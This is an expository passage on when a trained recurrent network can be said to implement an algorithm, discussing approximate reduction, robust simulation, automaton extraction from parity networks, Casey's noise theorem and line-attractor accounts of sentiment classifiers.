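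Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, shows how the domain and the horizon are connected. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave, and the bridge map takes the wave to its average position and momentum. These averages approximately obey Newton's laws as long as the wave is a narrow packet, so narrow packets form the domain. Packets spread over time, and when one becomes too wide, it leaves the domain and its averages stop following Newton's laws. The packets of heavier particles spread more slowly, so their horizon is longer.

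Rosaler replaces Schaffner's vague "strong analogy" with a number, the largest gap between the translated trajectory and the one the simpler model predicts. The rest of his procedure follows Nagel and Schaffner quite closely. Physicists derive from the detailed dynamics that, on a restricted domain, the translated state approximately obeys the simpler model's law.

Even if a law holds approximately at each moment, the trajectories may not stay close. Rosaler says that if the translated state obeys the simpler law with an error of at most η in its rate of change, the trajectories agree to within ηT over a time T. That bound is too small when the simpler law drives neighbouring states apart. For example, if the law makes a quantity grow at a rate equal to its size, a constant error of η produces a gap of η(e^T − 1), which after ten units of time is about 22,000η instead of 10η.

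Something similar happens with automata. In the parity automaton, one wrong transition makes every later state wrong until another mistake cancels it. If a network computing parity makes the wrong transition on one step in a thousand, at random, its single-step accuracy is 99.9%, but after 1,000 steps its state is wrong about 43% of the time. In the memory with *set* and *reset*, the next *set* or *reset* command erases any earlier error. The single-step accuracy a network needs therefore depends on the algorithm.

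Almost any two systems satisfy the approximate condition if ε is large enough, or if the domain and horizon are small enough, so these values cannot be chosen freely. Rosaler sets them by observing how accurately the simpler model tracks the system, for how long and from which starting states. The detailed model has to match the simpler one within those limits. He therefore treats reduction as a relation among the two models and the system they describe. For a trained network, a natural counterpart is to measure where the algorithm predicts the outputs correctly, which researchers can do without looking inside the network, and then to require the internal match over that same range. They need to fix the range first, or they could shrink it afterwards to wherever the match happens to hold.

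In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2015), Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues let the user specify which observable matters, how serious errors are, and how much weight each future time gets. For a flock of birds, the observable might be the flock's centre of mass instead of the position of each bird. The best description is the one whose map, dynamics and predictions together best balance accuracy against the computation required. This method is better suited to finding a useful simplification than to deciding whether a network runs a particular algorithm, because changing how heavily computation is penalised changes the answer even though the network stays the same.

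### Placing a case between smooth and loose

The definitions of smooth and loose reduction used for theories translate naturally into Rosaler's quantities, though he doesn't draw this distinction himself. A reduction of an algorithm to a network's dynamics is smooth if a single π works with negligible error for all the states the network reaches on the inputs people use it for, and for as long as they run it. It is loose if the error is noticeable, if the match holds for only some of those states or inputs, if it ends too early, or if different parts of state space need different maps. There is no reduction if the match holds only over ranges too small to cover the behaviour the algorithm was supposed to explain.

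By this standard, the parity automaton reduces smoothly to the unit with a = 2, even with moderate noise. With a = 0.9 and worst-case errors of 0.01 per step, a unit that starts at 1 is guaranteed to have the correct sign for only seventeen steps, so the reduction is loose for anyone who needs longer streams. The two-state memory with a steady input of −0.6 is similar, with a horizon of eleven steps.

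*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* treats a network as a function f from inputs to outputs and distinguishes two ways to simplify what it does. One is to restrict the inputs and describe f exactly on a subset of them. The other is to coarsen the outputs by composing f with a second function that merges some of them. The resulting description covers every input but gives only part of the information about each output.

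Suppose a parity network outputs 0.93 where the automaton outputs 1. Rounding coarsens the output, so a claim about the rounded output can cover streams of every length but can't explain why the network produced 0.93 rather than 0.99. A claim about streams of at most twenty symbols restricts the input instead. It could account for the 0.93 exactly, but it wouldn't cover a twenty-first symbol.

*Subsets and quotients in interpretability* gives examples of both. One project restricted the inputs to one specific type of sentence and explained in detail how GPT-2 small, a language model, completes it. The idea that image classifiers detect curves first and combine them into more complicated features describes the whole network, but only roughly. The two approaches nearly coincide for the modular-addition networks, where the "subset" that researchers explained is almost everything the network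 does. A reader of the post pointed out that high-level models also restrict the inputs, because they work only within some domain. The approximate commuting condition supports this point to some extent, because π merges states while D and I limit where the merged description applies. A loose reduction can involve both kinds of loss, and it helps to report them separately.

### Keeping the work out of the map

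The commuting condition puts no limit on how complicated π can be, so it can hold even when π does all of the computation. For example, a network with the update F(h, x) = (h + x)/2, starting from zero, only stores its input. In binary, each update writes the new symbol directly after the point and shifts the older ones to the right, so after the stream 1, 0, 1 the state is 0.101, or 0.625 in decimal. If π maps each state to the parity of the number of ones in its binary expansion, the commuting condition for parity holds exactly.

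In *Computational Dynamical Systems*, Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) construct a much more extreme case. Their system acts on points in a square, halving one coordinate at every step and leaving the other fixed. The fixed coordinate encodes a starting configuration of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The shrinking coordinate encodes the number of steps that have passed. A decoder then runs the Turing machine from that configuration for that number of steps and outputs the result, so the match is perfect even though the system itself only counts steps.

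To exclude such cases, Cotler and Rezchikov define a computational dynamical system with these parts:

- a dynamical system f and a discrete machine that it is supposed to simulate;
- an encoder, which gives a point in state space for each configuration of the machine;
- a decoder, which assigns configurations to points and can leave some points without one;
- a slowdown, the number of updates of f that correspond to one step of the machine.

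The decoder plays the role of π. Decoding an encoded configuration must give back the same configuration. Also, if the system starts anywhere in the region that decodes to a configuration and runs for the number of updates given by the slowdown, it must end in the region that decodes to the machine's next configuration. The slowdown allows for cases like Giunti's, in which two steps of the emulator correspond to one step of the emulated system.

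The encoder and decoder must also be computationally simple. A match shows only that either the system or the decoder is at least as complex as the simulated machine. If the decoder is simpler than the machine, the system must be at least as complex as the machine. Cotler and Rezchikov model the encoder and decoder as idealised computers that handle real numbers, and they limit the decoder's running time by the length of its output. The binary parity decoder breaks this limit because its answer is a single word, while the number of digits it must read grows with the stream.

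This limit on the decoder's running time is rather weak for small automata. A two-state automaton has answers of fixed length, so the decoder only has to finish within some fixed time, which could be enormous. Researchers who test such an automaton on a network need a stricter rule, such as requiring flat boundaries between the regions. Philosophers also dispute whether restricting the map is enough to prevent almost any physical system from counting as a computer.

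### Robustness and what it excludes

Cotler and Rezchikov call a simulation robust if each configuration has a solid, closed region of state space with the encoded point inside it. A small error in the starting state then makes no difference. Many earlier constructions assigned a single point to each configuration, so even the smallest error could make them fail. The binary parity network has the same weakness. The state 0.5 encodes one 1 and is therefore *odd*, but adding any sufficiently small power of one half adds a second 1 and makes it *even*.

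Cotler and Rezchikov leave systems that receive a stream of inputs, including recurrent networks, to separate work. If we require their condition to hold for each input symbol, it distinguishes the two parity units. With a = 2, the region from 0.5 to 1 can stand for *even* and the region from −1 to −0.5 for *odd*. An input of 0 keeps the state in its region, and an input of 1 moves it to the other region.

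With a = 0.9, no such regions exist. During a long run of zeros in the input, the state must stay in the *even* region while its magnitude shrinks towards zero. Since the region includes its boundary, it must contain zero. By the same argument, the *odd* region must also contain zero, but a decoder can't give both answers for the same state. So the unit with a = 0.9 satisfies the commuting condition at every step but fails to simulate parity robustly.

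Cotler and Rezchikov use similar arguments to prove their main theorems. They construct a smooth system on a two-dimensional disk that robustly simulates a universal Turing machine, and they prove that two large classes of dynamics cannot robustly simulate one.

Systems that preserve volume and have only a finite volume to move in, as many idealised frictionless mechanical systems do, are one class that cannot implement a universal machine. A universal machine can count upwards forever, which requires infinitely many separate regions, each of which the system carries into the next. Since the system preserves volume, no region can be smaller than the one before it, and infinitely many such regions do not fit into a finite volume.

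The other class, Axiom A systems, includes standard examples of chaos and systems that run downhill until they come to rest. In the long run, every trajectory approaches one of finitely many basic pieces, such as a fixed point, a cycle or a chaotic set. A memory that holds one of n items unchanged needs a region for each item that the dynamics never leave. Cotler and Rezchikov show that each such region must contain at least one basic piece. So n can't exceed the number of basic pieces, whereas a universal machine contains memories for every n.

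The same counting argument applies to the parity units when the input stays at zero. With a = 0.9, zero is the only fixed point and attracts every state, so the unit cannot store two items. With a = 2, the unit has two attractors, which is enough to store two items.

These theorems allow a network to run a finite automaton, which needs only finitely many regions. They count against stronger claims, such as that a network with a certain kind of dynamics runs arbitrary programs. Their notion of robustness covers errors in the starting state but not fresh noise at every step, and it allows the tolerated error to keep shrinking across infinitely many configurations. Cotler and Rezchikov note that if the same amount of noise disturbs every state, the system becomes essentially a random process with finitely many states.

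### When a partition gives an exact symbolic system

Symbolic dynamics is a much older method of turning continuous dynamics into symbols. It divides the state space into labelled regions and records the label of the state at each step. For example, one map doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting at 0.3, it produces the sequence 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. If the lower half of the interval is labelled 0 and the upper half 1, the labels are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. These are the first binary digits of 0.3, and the full sequence of labels determines the starting point.

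For a one-dimensional stretching map like this one, the symbols form an exact system if the map carries each region onto a union of whole regions. The current label alone then determines which labels can come next. Such a partition is called a Markov partition. The doubling map carries each half onto the whole interval, so each label can be followed by either label. If the cut were at 0.6, the map would carry the upper region onto the numbers from 0.2 to 1, which cover only part of the lower region.

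The commuting condition restricts transitions more than symbolic dynamics does, because for a given input it requires all states in a region to move into the same region. The halves of the doubling map fail this condition, since some states labelled 0 move to states labelled 0 and others to states labelled 1. In symbolic dynamics, the labels should ideally preserve everything about the starting point, whereas a reduction to an algorithm deliberately discards detail, as the parity map discards the magnitude of h.

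Cotler and Rezchikov give several reasons why symbolic dynamics can't replace their definition. Different partitions of one system can produce symbol sequences of very different complexity, so the sequences don't measure what the system can compute. A list of possible sequences also doesn't show that the system runs any given algorithm. Many systems provably have Markov partitions, but the regions in these partitions often have fractal boundaries, which a simple decoder may be unable to compute.

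### Closed levels

We can also judge a partition statistically, by asking whether the discarded detail would have helped to predict the labels. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) compare a good high-level description to software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b, not on the particular electrons in the transistors. They call a level of description with this property closed, and distinguish several kinds of closure.

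A level is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does. Rosas and colleagues define causal closure by comparing two machines. The first groups high-level histories that lead to the same predictions about the high-level future. The second groups microscopic histories that lead to the same predictions about that future. If the second machine makes no distinctions beyond those of the first, the level is causally closed and can be controlled by intervening only on high-level variables. Computational closure requires the first machine to be a coarse-grained version of the machine that describes the microscopic process.

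The parity units show when a level is closed. Without noise, and with the inputs known, the present sign of h is enough to predict every later sign for either value of a. With random noise and a = 0.9, the magnitude of h also helps predict later signs, because noise is much more likely to flip the sign of a state at 0.05 than one at 0.7. With a = 2 and errors that stay below 0.26, the sign alone is still enough once the network has settled.

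Rosas and colleagues are certain only that causal closure is necessary for software, but they explore what follows if it is also sufficient. Closure alone seems too weak to identify an algorithm, because even a label that never changes satisfies it, being perfectly predictable from its own past. Causal abstraction is a related but more demanding test that matches interventions on a network with interventions on an algorithm.

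A network can also have several closed levels. Rosas and colleagues find that computationally closed levels form a nested hierarchy, and Rosaler shows how to chain maps, as do Cotler and Rezchikov. If one map takes hidden states to states of a simpler dynamical system, and another takes those to states of an automaton, applying them in turn maps hidden states directly to automaton states, provided the states stay in the domains of both maps.

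This affects the choice between the two parity machines. Suppose a network counts ones modulo four, and a map π takes its hidden states to the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3. Merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 gives a second map, which satisfies the commuting condition for the two-state machine. Finding a map for the two-state machine therefore doesn't show that the network lacks the four-state one. To rule that out, one must show that no finer map satisfies the condition for the four-state machine. This is easy for the unit with a = 2, because a state at 0.958 returns to 0.958 after two ones, and no map can assign one point both a count of zero and a count of two.

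## Networks that carry out finite automata

The weights of the parity unit with a = 2 were chosen to make it satisfy the commuting condition. A network that learned to run the automaton through ordinary training would be stronger evidence for smooth reduction. The streaming parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe are probably the best example, because their study also explains how the automaton forms.

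Their main network has one recurrent layer of 100 units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They trained it on all 2,046 streams of one to ten symbols, using plain gradient descent from small random weights. The error nevertheless fell to zero on much longer streams, which they tested up to length 10,000.

### Reading off the automaton

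To extract an automaton, van Rossem and Saxe run the network on every training stream and record the final hidden state. Each hidden state becomes a state of the automaton, but they merge any two that are closer together than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. To find the transition for a symbol, they apply the network's update with that symbol and see which recorded state the result matches. The readout supplies the automaton's output.

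If two streams lead to exactly the same hidden state, the network responds identically to any symbols that follow. Once enough streams share hidden states, every transition from the states found so far leads to another of those states. These states and transitions then form a finite automaton that gives an output for streams of any length.

This explains how training on streams of at most ten symbols can be enough. Suppose the network can reach each state on the list in at most nine symbols. One more symbol makes a stream of at most ten, which the network has learned to classify correctly. So every transition leads to a state with the right parity, and the same holds after any number of transitions. The argument treats hidden states as identical when they are only very close, so it fails after enough steps if small differences between them grow.

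Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the extraction throughout training. At first the automaton had only a few states, with random outputs, because the small initial weights kept the hidden states close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every stream, so the network had in effect memorised its training data. At about the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. When the automaton became finite, the error dropped suddenly for all stream lengths at once. The average distance between hidden states never fell during training, so the mergers don't come from an overall shrinking of these distances below the cutoff.

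### Why hidden states merge

Two hidden states are unlikely to coincide by chance in a space of 100 dimensions. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation for why they do relies on the continuity of the readout. Suppose two streams require the same output and the network already produces it for one of them. Moving the other stream's hidden state towards that of the first also moves its output towards the correct value, so reducing the error can bring the two states together.

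They model this without the details of any architecture. Two nearby hidden states can move freely during training, and so can the smooth functions that turn them into outputs after each of N possible continuations. The final distance d between the hidden states is then given by

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the correct outputs for the two streams differ over the continuations. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with N and with how strongly the outputs initially depend on the hidden state. The states merge if B is zero and A is negative. In terms of stream lengths, this becomes roughly

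the correct outputs agree after every continuation, and C < N·G^(n−m)

Here C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter stream, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the factor by which one update shrinks distances at the start of training, which is below 1 when the initial weights are small. If G is 0.5 and n is 0, the right-hand side is 4N for streams of two symbols and 256N for streams of eight. Merging should therefore be easier with longer streams, more data, and smaller initial weights.

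The model predicts that only pairs of streams with the same correct future outputs will merge. Van Rossem and Saxe found 103,460 merged pairs, and all agreed on every possible future output. This is weaker evidence than it seems from the number of pairs. A network that fits its training data must give different outputs for even and odd streams, so an even stream and an odd stream can't share a hidden state. The pairs also aren't independent, since just 455 streams sharing one hidden state would make 103,285 pairs.

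The other predictions provide better evidence. Mergers occurred only when both streams were longer than a certain threshold. Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the initial weight scale, and tested the resulting networks, which had all fitted their training data, on 30 streams of length 100. Networks with too little data or too large initial weights performed at chance on these streams, while those on the other side of a sharp boundary classified every stream correctly. So the parity automaton may describe one network beyond the training lengths but not another with the same design and an equally good training score.

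The simple model does not explain why agreeing states first move apart to form the tree. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to the states moving at different speeds. The network applies its update more often to a longer stream, so changing the weights tends to move that stream's hidden state further. One state can then outpace the other before the two meet. A second version of the model reproduces this separation, which was more common in the experiments among pairs of streams with very different lengths.

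The results were similar with tanh in place of ReLU and with networks trained on randomly generated automata with one to seven states. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used a different extraction method and obtained faithful automata for every language in the Tomita benchmark, a standard set of small test languages. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths up to 1,000.

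Van Rossem and Saxe's result for a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, is much weaker. They trained a single-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and counted its distinct internal states. Its hidden states showed no clear merging, but the number of distinct attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the input draws on the others, first rose and then fell as patterns merged. However, the count depended heavily on the cutoff for counting states as distinct, and a much larger or smaller cutoff gave either a single state or every possible state throughout training. A transformer also lacks the recurrent update that turns merged states into transitions of an automaton.

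### Kolen's objection

The extraction depends on a cutoff that the researchers choose, which makes it vulnerable to an objection Kolen raised in the 1990s. In *Fool's Gold*, he argued that automata extracted from recurrent networks can be illusions. In automata theory, two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Extraction methods usually group hidden states by how close they are, but Kolen pointed out that close states can give very different outputs on later inputs.

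His example is a network of three units whose output is A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, some points gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole attractor. Starting with a smaller ball would delay the split but not prevent it. An extraction method that treats the ball as one state will eventually assign this state several successors for the same input, which a deterministic automaton does not allow.

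Kolen also argues that the researcher's bias, through the choice of labels, determines whether a dynamical system counts as a finite automaton. Suppose a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer regularly notes whether it is on the left or the right. The record consists of runs of *r* followed by runs of *l*, with lengths that differ by at most one. Together, the records for many different speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because recognising it requires counting without limit. A context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of rule system, can generate it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, even a context-free grammar is not enough, although the motion is the same.

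The circle is only a loose analogy for a trained network. The unlimited counting comes from pooling many speeds, and a single speed gives at most three patterns of runs. More importantly, a parity network has specified inputs and a readout, so an observer can't label its states at will. Kolen's own definition of a state supplies a partition if we group together hidden states that lead to the same outputs under every possible continuation. Tino, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that if a network exactly mimics an automaton that has no redundant states, the groups the network can reach correspond one-to-one to the automaton's states and have the same transitions.

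The worry about sensitivity is harder to dismiss. Tino and colleagues note that, without noise, some hidden states in one group may be arbitrarily close to states in other groups. The correct partition would still exist, but an arbitrarily small error could move the network into the wrong group.

### What tolerance to noise requires

A network that keeps working despite errors of a fixed size cannot have this kind of sensitivity. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton (the one with the fewest states) for that computation. In his set-up, as Tino and colleagues describe it, the hidden state may land anywhere within a fixed distance of where the exact update would put it, as happens with rounding errors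 on a computer, and the network must still classify every string correctly.

To reconstruct the main reasoning, let ε be the largest possible error at each step, including any error in the starting state.

1. For each automaton state q, let R(q) be the set of all hidden states the network can reach, with any permitted errors, after streams that put the automaton in q.
2. The network must give correct outputs for every continuation from every point in R(q), since errors may have taken it to any of them.
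3. Any two states of a minimal automaton differ in their outputs after some continuation. The same hidden state can't be correct for both, so the sets do not overlap.
4. The latest error can put the hidden state anywhere within ε of its exact position, so each set contains a ball of radius ε.
5. When input x takes the automaton from q to q′, the network's update takes every point in R(q) to a point in R(q′).

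*DTRNN based on sigmoid units* summarises Casey's result in similar terms, with closed, non-overlapping regions that have non-empty interiors. The result answers Kolen's objection for networks that meet its conditions. Nearby hidden states may still spread apart within a region, but the same input can't send them to regions with different futures. Casey also showed that a fine enough grid of equal cubes can separate the regions, so a grid-based extraction method can work. This doesn't help much in practice for a network with 100 units, because halving the side of the cubes multiplies their number by about 10^30.

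The automaton also determines some of the network's attractors. If the automaton stays in state q when it reads x, repeating x keeps the network inside R(q), and Casey showed that the network must have an attractor for that constant input. The parity unit with a = 2 has one at 0.958 and another at −0.958 when it reads only zeros. When it reads only ones, it settles into alternating between these two values, as the automaton alternates between *even* and *odd*. In networks they trained, Tino and colleagues found that loops in the automaton appeared as attracting fixed points and a cycle through five states as an attracting orbit of period five.

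Only finitely many non-overlapping balls of radius ε fit into a bounded state space. A bounded network that tolerates such errors can therefore do only what a finite automaton can. Casey's original proof of this corollary had a flaw, which *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) fixed. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved a similar limit for a broad class of noisy analog systems.

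A finite automaton can still be far too large to explain anything. If each unit takes values between −1 and 1 with an error of up to 0.26, one unit can hold at most four regions, and 100 units can hold at most 4^100, or about 10^60.

### Networks that escape the theorem

Casey's theorem doesn't apply to a network that works only without noise. Suppose a hidden state starts at 1, halves with every *a* and doubles with every *b*. It returns to 1 after equal numbers of each, so in exact arithmetic it can count without limit. But the state is 0.0156 after six *a*s and 0.0078 after seven, so an error of 0.01 can confuse the two. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that learned to do something similar. They predict context-free and context-sensitive languages by using transient dynamics, the movement of the hidden state before it settles. A finite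 automaton can match such a network only on strings of limited length.

The theorem also does not cover networks that were meant to learn an automaton but fail on long strings. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attribute such failures to unstable internal representations of the automaton's states. The parity unit with a = 0.9 has the same weakness. Tino and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes extract the correct automaton even from a network that performs poorly on long strings, so extracting it does not establish a reduction that holds for all lengths.

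Omlin and Giles also prove that a simple algorithm can construct second-order networks with stable representations. In these networks, the inputs multiply the hidden state, as in the hand-built parity unit. Increasing that unit's weight from 0.9 to 2 similarly stabilizes its representation. A network with continuous activations can therefore run an automaton reliably if its weights are suitable.

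It is less clear how much noise van Rossem and Saxe's trained network tolerates. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so the argument that only finitely many regions fit doesn't apply directly. The five steps above, however, don't need a bounded space. Correct outputs at length 10,000 are good evidence that ordinary rounding errors don't make the outputs wrong. A more demanding test would add larger errors to the hidden state at every step and find the size at which the outputs become wrong.

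### Attractors joined by inputs

Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, show how to study both the states and the switches between them. They trained networks on a memory task with two input channels. The input is usually zero, but occasionally a 1 or −1 arrives on one channel, and the network must keep outputting the latest non-zero value from each. The task requires an automaton with four states and five possible inputs, which gives 20 transitions.

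Their algorithm builds a graph from the network's trajectory. The nodes are stable fixed points, and the edges are excitable connections, routes from one fixed point to another that the network takes only if pushed hard enough. The size of the push needed is the excitability threshold, which they use to assess how well the network resists noise. In the earlier one-unit memory, a single negative input must exceed about 1.9 in size to switch the state from 0.96 to the negative side. A steady negative input needs to exceed only about 0.53, so the threshold also depends on how long a disturbance lasts.

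Casey's guarantee requires noise with a maximum size, but the noise in their networks is Gaussian and has no maximum. A large enough error will eventually cause a wrong transition, so the reduction holds only for a limited time. The expected time can be very long if the thresholds are high.

Ceni and colleagues also found that the hidden state moves mostly in a few dimensions but occasionally uses others when it switches between fixed points. A researcher who keeps only the directions with the most variance could therefore see the automaton's states but miss some of its transitions.

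### What the reduction identifies

An automaton state is best identified with a region of the network's state space. A fixed point is too small, because the hidden state rarely sits exactly on one while symbols keep arriving, and different inputs can have different attractors. A transition corresponds to the network's update for a given symbol, which maps one region into another. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* expresses this as f_x(R(q)) ⊆ R(q′), where f_x is the update for input x, which is the commuting condition in terms of regions.

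For parity, the regions are easy to find because Van Rossem and Saxe's readout is linear. A flat boundary separates the hidden states whose output is closer to 0 from those whose output is closer to 1. A bridging map based on this boundary adds no computation of its own. But it also makes the match easy to obtain, because the correct output in this task always identifies the automaton's state. Any network that gives correct outputs at every step therefore satisfies the condition along its own trajectories. The dynamics explain why the match should continue on untested streams.

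The trained network's automaton has far more states than the two needed for parity. The merger condition predicts some of this redundancy, because short streams fail to merge. Some longer streams that agree on all future outputs also stay separate, perhaps because their hidden states never come close during training. Van Rossem and Saxe remove the redundant states with Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for finding the smallest equivalent automaton. It first groups states with the same output, then splits a group whenever the same symbol takes some of its members to one group and some to another. The parity network needs no further split, which leaves *even* and *odd*.

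We can identify *even* with a region despite the redundant states, because the region can consist of many separate clusters, which are all the same state by Kolen's definition. Some of these clusters matter only briefly. If the hidden state for a short stream has merged with no other, the network visits it only at the start of that stream.

The redundancy does undermine the stronger claim that the network's internal steps are only those of the two-state machine. The larger automaton also satisfies the commuting condition, as the four-state machine does for a network that counts ones modulo four. If an experimenter moved the hidden state from one *even* cluster to another, the outputs would stay correct, but the network could take a different path through its larger automaton. The two-state machine reduces smoothly as an account of what the network keeps track of, but describing every distinction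 the network makes internally requires the larger automaton.

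## Networks that store quantities in continuous states

A parity network needs to track only two states, but other tasks require a network to remember a quantity, such as how favourable a review has been so far, which way an animal is facing, or how many symbols the network has read. The possible values of a quantity can lie arbitrarily close together, so the network cannot give each one a well-separated region of state space. Algorithms that store quantities therefore tend to fit a network's dynamics only approximately. They can still reduce loosely if the dynamics imply a corrected version of the algorithm.

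### From slow points to memory times

Researchers usually study such networks with fixed-point analysis, which searches for states of minimal speed and was introduced by David Sussillo and Omri Barak in 2013. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied it to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They set the input to zero and started the search from states the network visits on real data, which kept the search in the part of state space the network uses. They kept the end points where the hidden units' mean squared change in one step was below 10⁻⁸. At this cutoff, a typical unit can still move by up to 0.0001 per step, so many of the "fixed points" may only be slow points.

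Near each remaining point h*, they approximated the update by a linear rule:

Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t

Here Δh is the displacement from h*, J_rec is the Jacobian for the current state, and J_inp is the Jacobian for the input. A displacement along an eigenvector of J_rec with eigenvalue λ fades with a time constant of τ = |1/ln|λ|| steps.

The time constant τ is the number of steps after which about 37% of a displacement remains. It is about 9 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.9, about 100 for 0.99, and about 1,000 for 0.999. An integrator, a system that adds up its inputs, must have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 to add them perfectly. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, it keeps 0.99^100, or about 37%, of an input after 100 steps, and about 0.004% after 1,000.

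### Adding up the words of a review

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network on three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, which average about 175 words. Two or three dimensions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its hidden states. They found about 500 slow points along a single curve, which ran in the direction that the readout measures.

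Such a curve is called a line attractor. States off the curve quickly return to it, while states on it barely move, so the position along the curve can store a quantity. Words like "amazing" and "horrible" pushed the LSTM's state in opposite directions along the curve, while neutral words had little effect. The slowest eigenvalue had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. The other network designs and text collections gave similar results, although a simple recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. For texts in more than two classes, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues describe a simplex instead of a line, such as a triangle for three classes.

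These measurements suggest that the network computes a running sum:

s_t = s_{t−1} + v(x_t)

Here v(x) is the positive or negative valence of the word x, and the sign of the final sum determines the class. The bridging map takes a hidden state to its position along the line. The valences can also be computed from the dynamics as v(x) = ℓᵀJ_inp x, where projecting a displacement onto the left eigenvector ℓ gives how far it moves the state along the line.

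A bag-of-words classifier computes such a sum, adding a learned weight for every word and ignoring word order. It scored 93.4% on Yelp, while the three gated designs, which have learned switches that control what the state retains, scored between 95.1% and 95.8%. On IMDB film reviews, the bag-of-words classifier beat all four recurrent networks. A running sum is evidently a good way to do the task. The slow curve and the way words move the state along it are the evidence that the networks compute one.

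### A leaky sum

If we apply ℓ to both sides of the linear rule, the contributions of all the other eigenvectors drop out, leaving

s_t = λs_{t−1} + v(x_t)

The network computes a running sum only if λ, the fraction of the total it keeps at each step, is exactly 1. If λ is slightly smaller, the network computes a leaky sum, which loses a fixed fraction of its total at every step. With λ = 0.999, the first word of a 175-word review keeps 84% of its effect until the end, but the first word of a 2,000-word review keeps about 14%. The leak also limits how large the total can grow. With λ = 0.99, a hundred inputs of 1 add up to about 63 instead of 100, and further inputs of 1 never take the total past 100.

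This is Schaffner's pattern of reduction. The running sum is the original theory R, and the leaky sum is the corrected version R* that follows from the dynamics and the bridging map. R* explains why the running sum is wrong (the effects of early words fade) and why it works well for reviews that are short compared with the time constant. Even if every word of a 175-word review had the same valence, the leaky total with λ = 0.999 would be only 8% below the running sum.

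The derivation depends on the accuracy of the linear approximation, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues also tested. Its error over a single step was around 10% of the size of the state, and the errors accumulated over many steps. When they replaced the LSTM's update with the linear one, the classifications became much worse. A linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the problem was the approximation rather than a general limitation of linear models. The leaky sum seems to explain well how the network retains valence, but it doesn't reproduce the sequence of hidden states over a whole review.

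Treating all the slow points alike is also a problem, because a stable fixed point with λ below 1 draws in nearby states on the curve, so its neighbours cannot also be exact fixed points. The leaky sum describes the drift towards one such point. If the curve contains several, a state could settle at any of them, and a single leaky sum would not describe the whole curve.

The derivation is exact for linear networks. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) trained such networks to output a leaky sum of random noise. When the initial weights were small, training separated one eigenvalue from the rest until it matched the leak in the target, producing what they call a "detuned line attractor". When the initial weights are large, training can change the network's output while leaving its recurrent dynamics nearly fixed,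 so it need not create this separate slow direction.

### What the sum leaves out

Neither kind of sum can handle "not bad", because each word contributes the same valence whatever came before it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues left negation unexplained. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) addressed it in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. They first shuffled the words of each review, which reduced the accuracy of the gated networks by about 4%, to roughly the level of a bag-of-words classifier. This showed that the networks were using word order.

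A network trained on a toy language, in which "extremely" doubles the valence of the next word and "not" reverses the valence of the next four, again had a line attractor. "Extremely" pushed the network's state off the line for one step and "not" pushed it off for four. While the state was off the line, the network responded differently to other words.

The same thing happened in a network with gated recurrent units (GRUs) trained on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched the 10,000 most common words for those that most changed the network's sensitivity to the next input. They found "not", "never" and "very", along with less obvious words such as "zero" and "poisoning". Two directions accounted for 96% of the variance in the resulting displacements, which faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. Neither direction was visible in the two dimensions with the most variance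 overall, so an analysis of only those dimensions would have missed negation. When they removed the displacement at every step, the modifiers no longer had an effect, but the network still added up valences.

A word's position also affects how much it counts. The opening words count for more because the network's initial state lies off the line and acts like "extremely". The last words also count for more because part of their effect is short-lived and has not yet faded. Both effects are small. Removing the opening emphasis lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, and letting the final effects fade lowered it by 0.05.

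These findings suggest a further correction to the algorithm, in which each word adds its usual valence plus an extra amount that depends on recent modifiers. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built such a model, with modifier effects that decay exponentially. It raised the bag-of-words score on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%.

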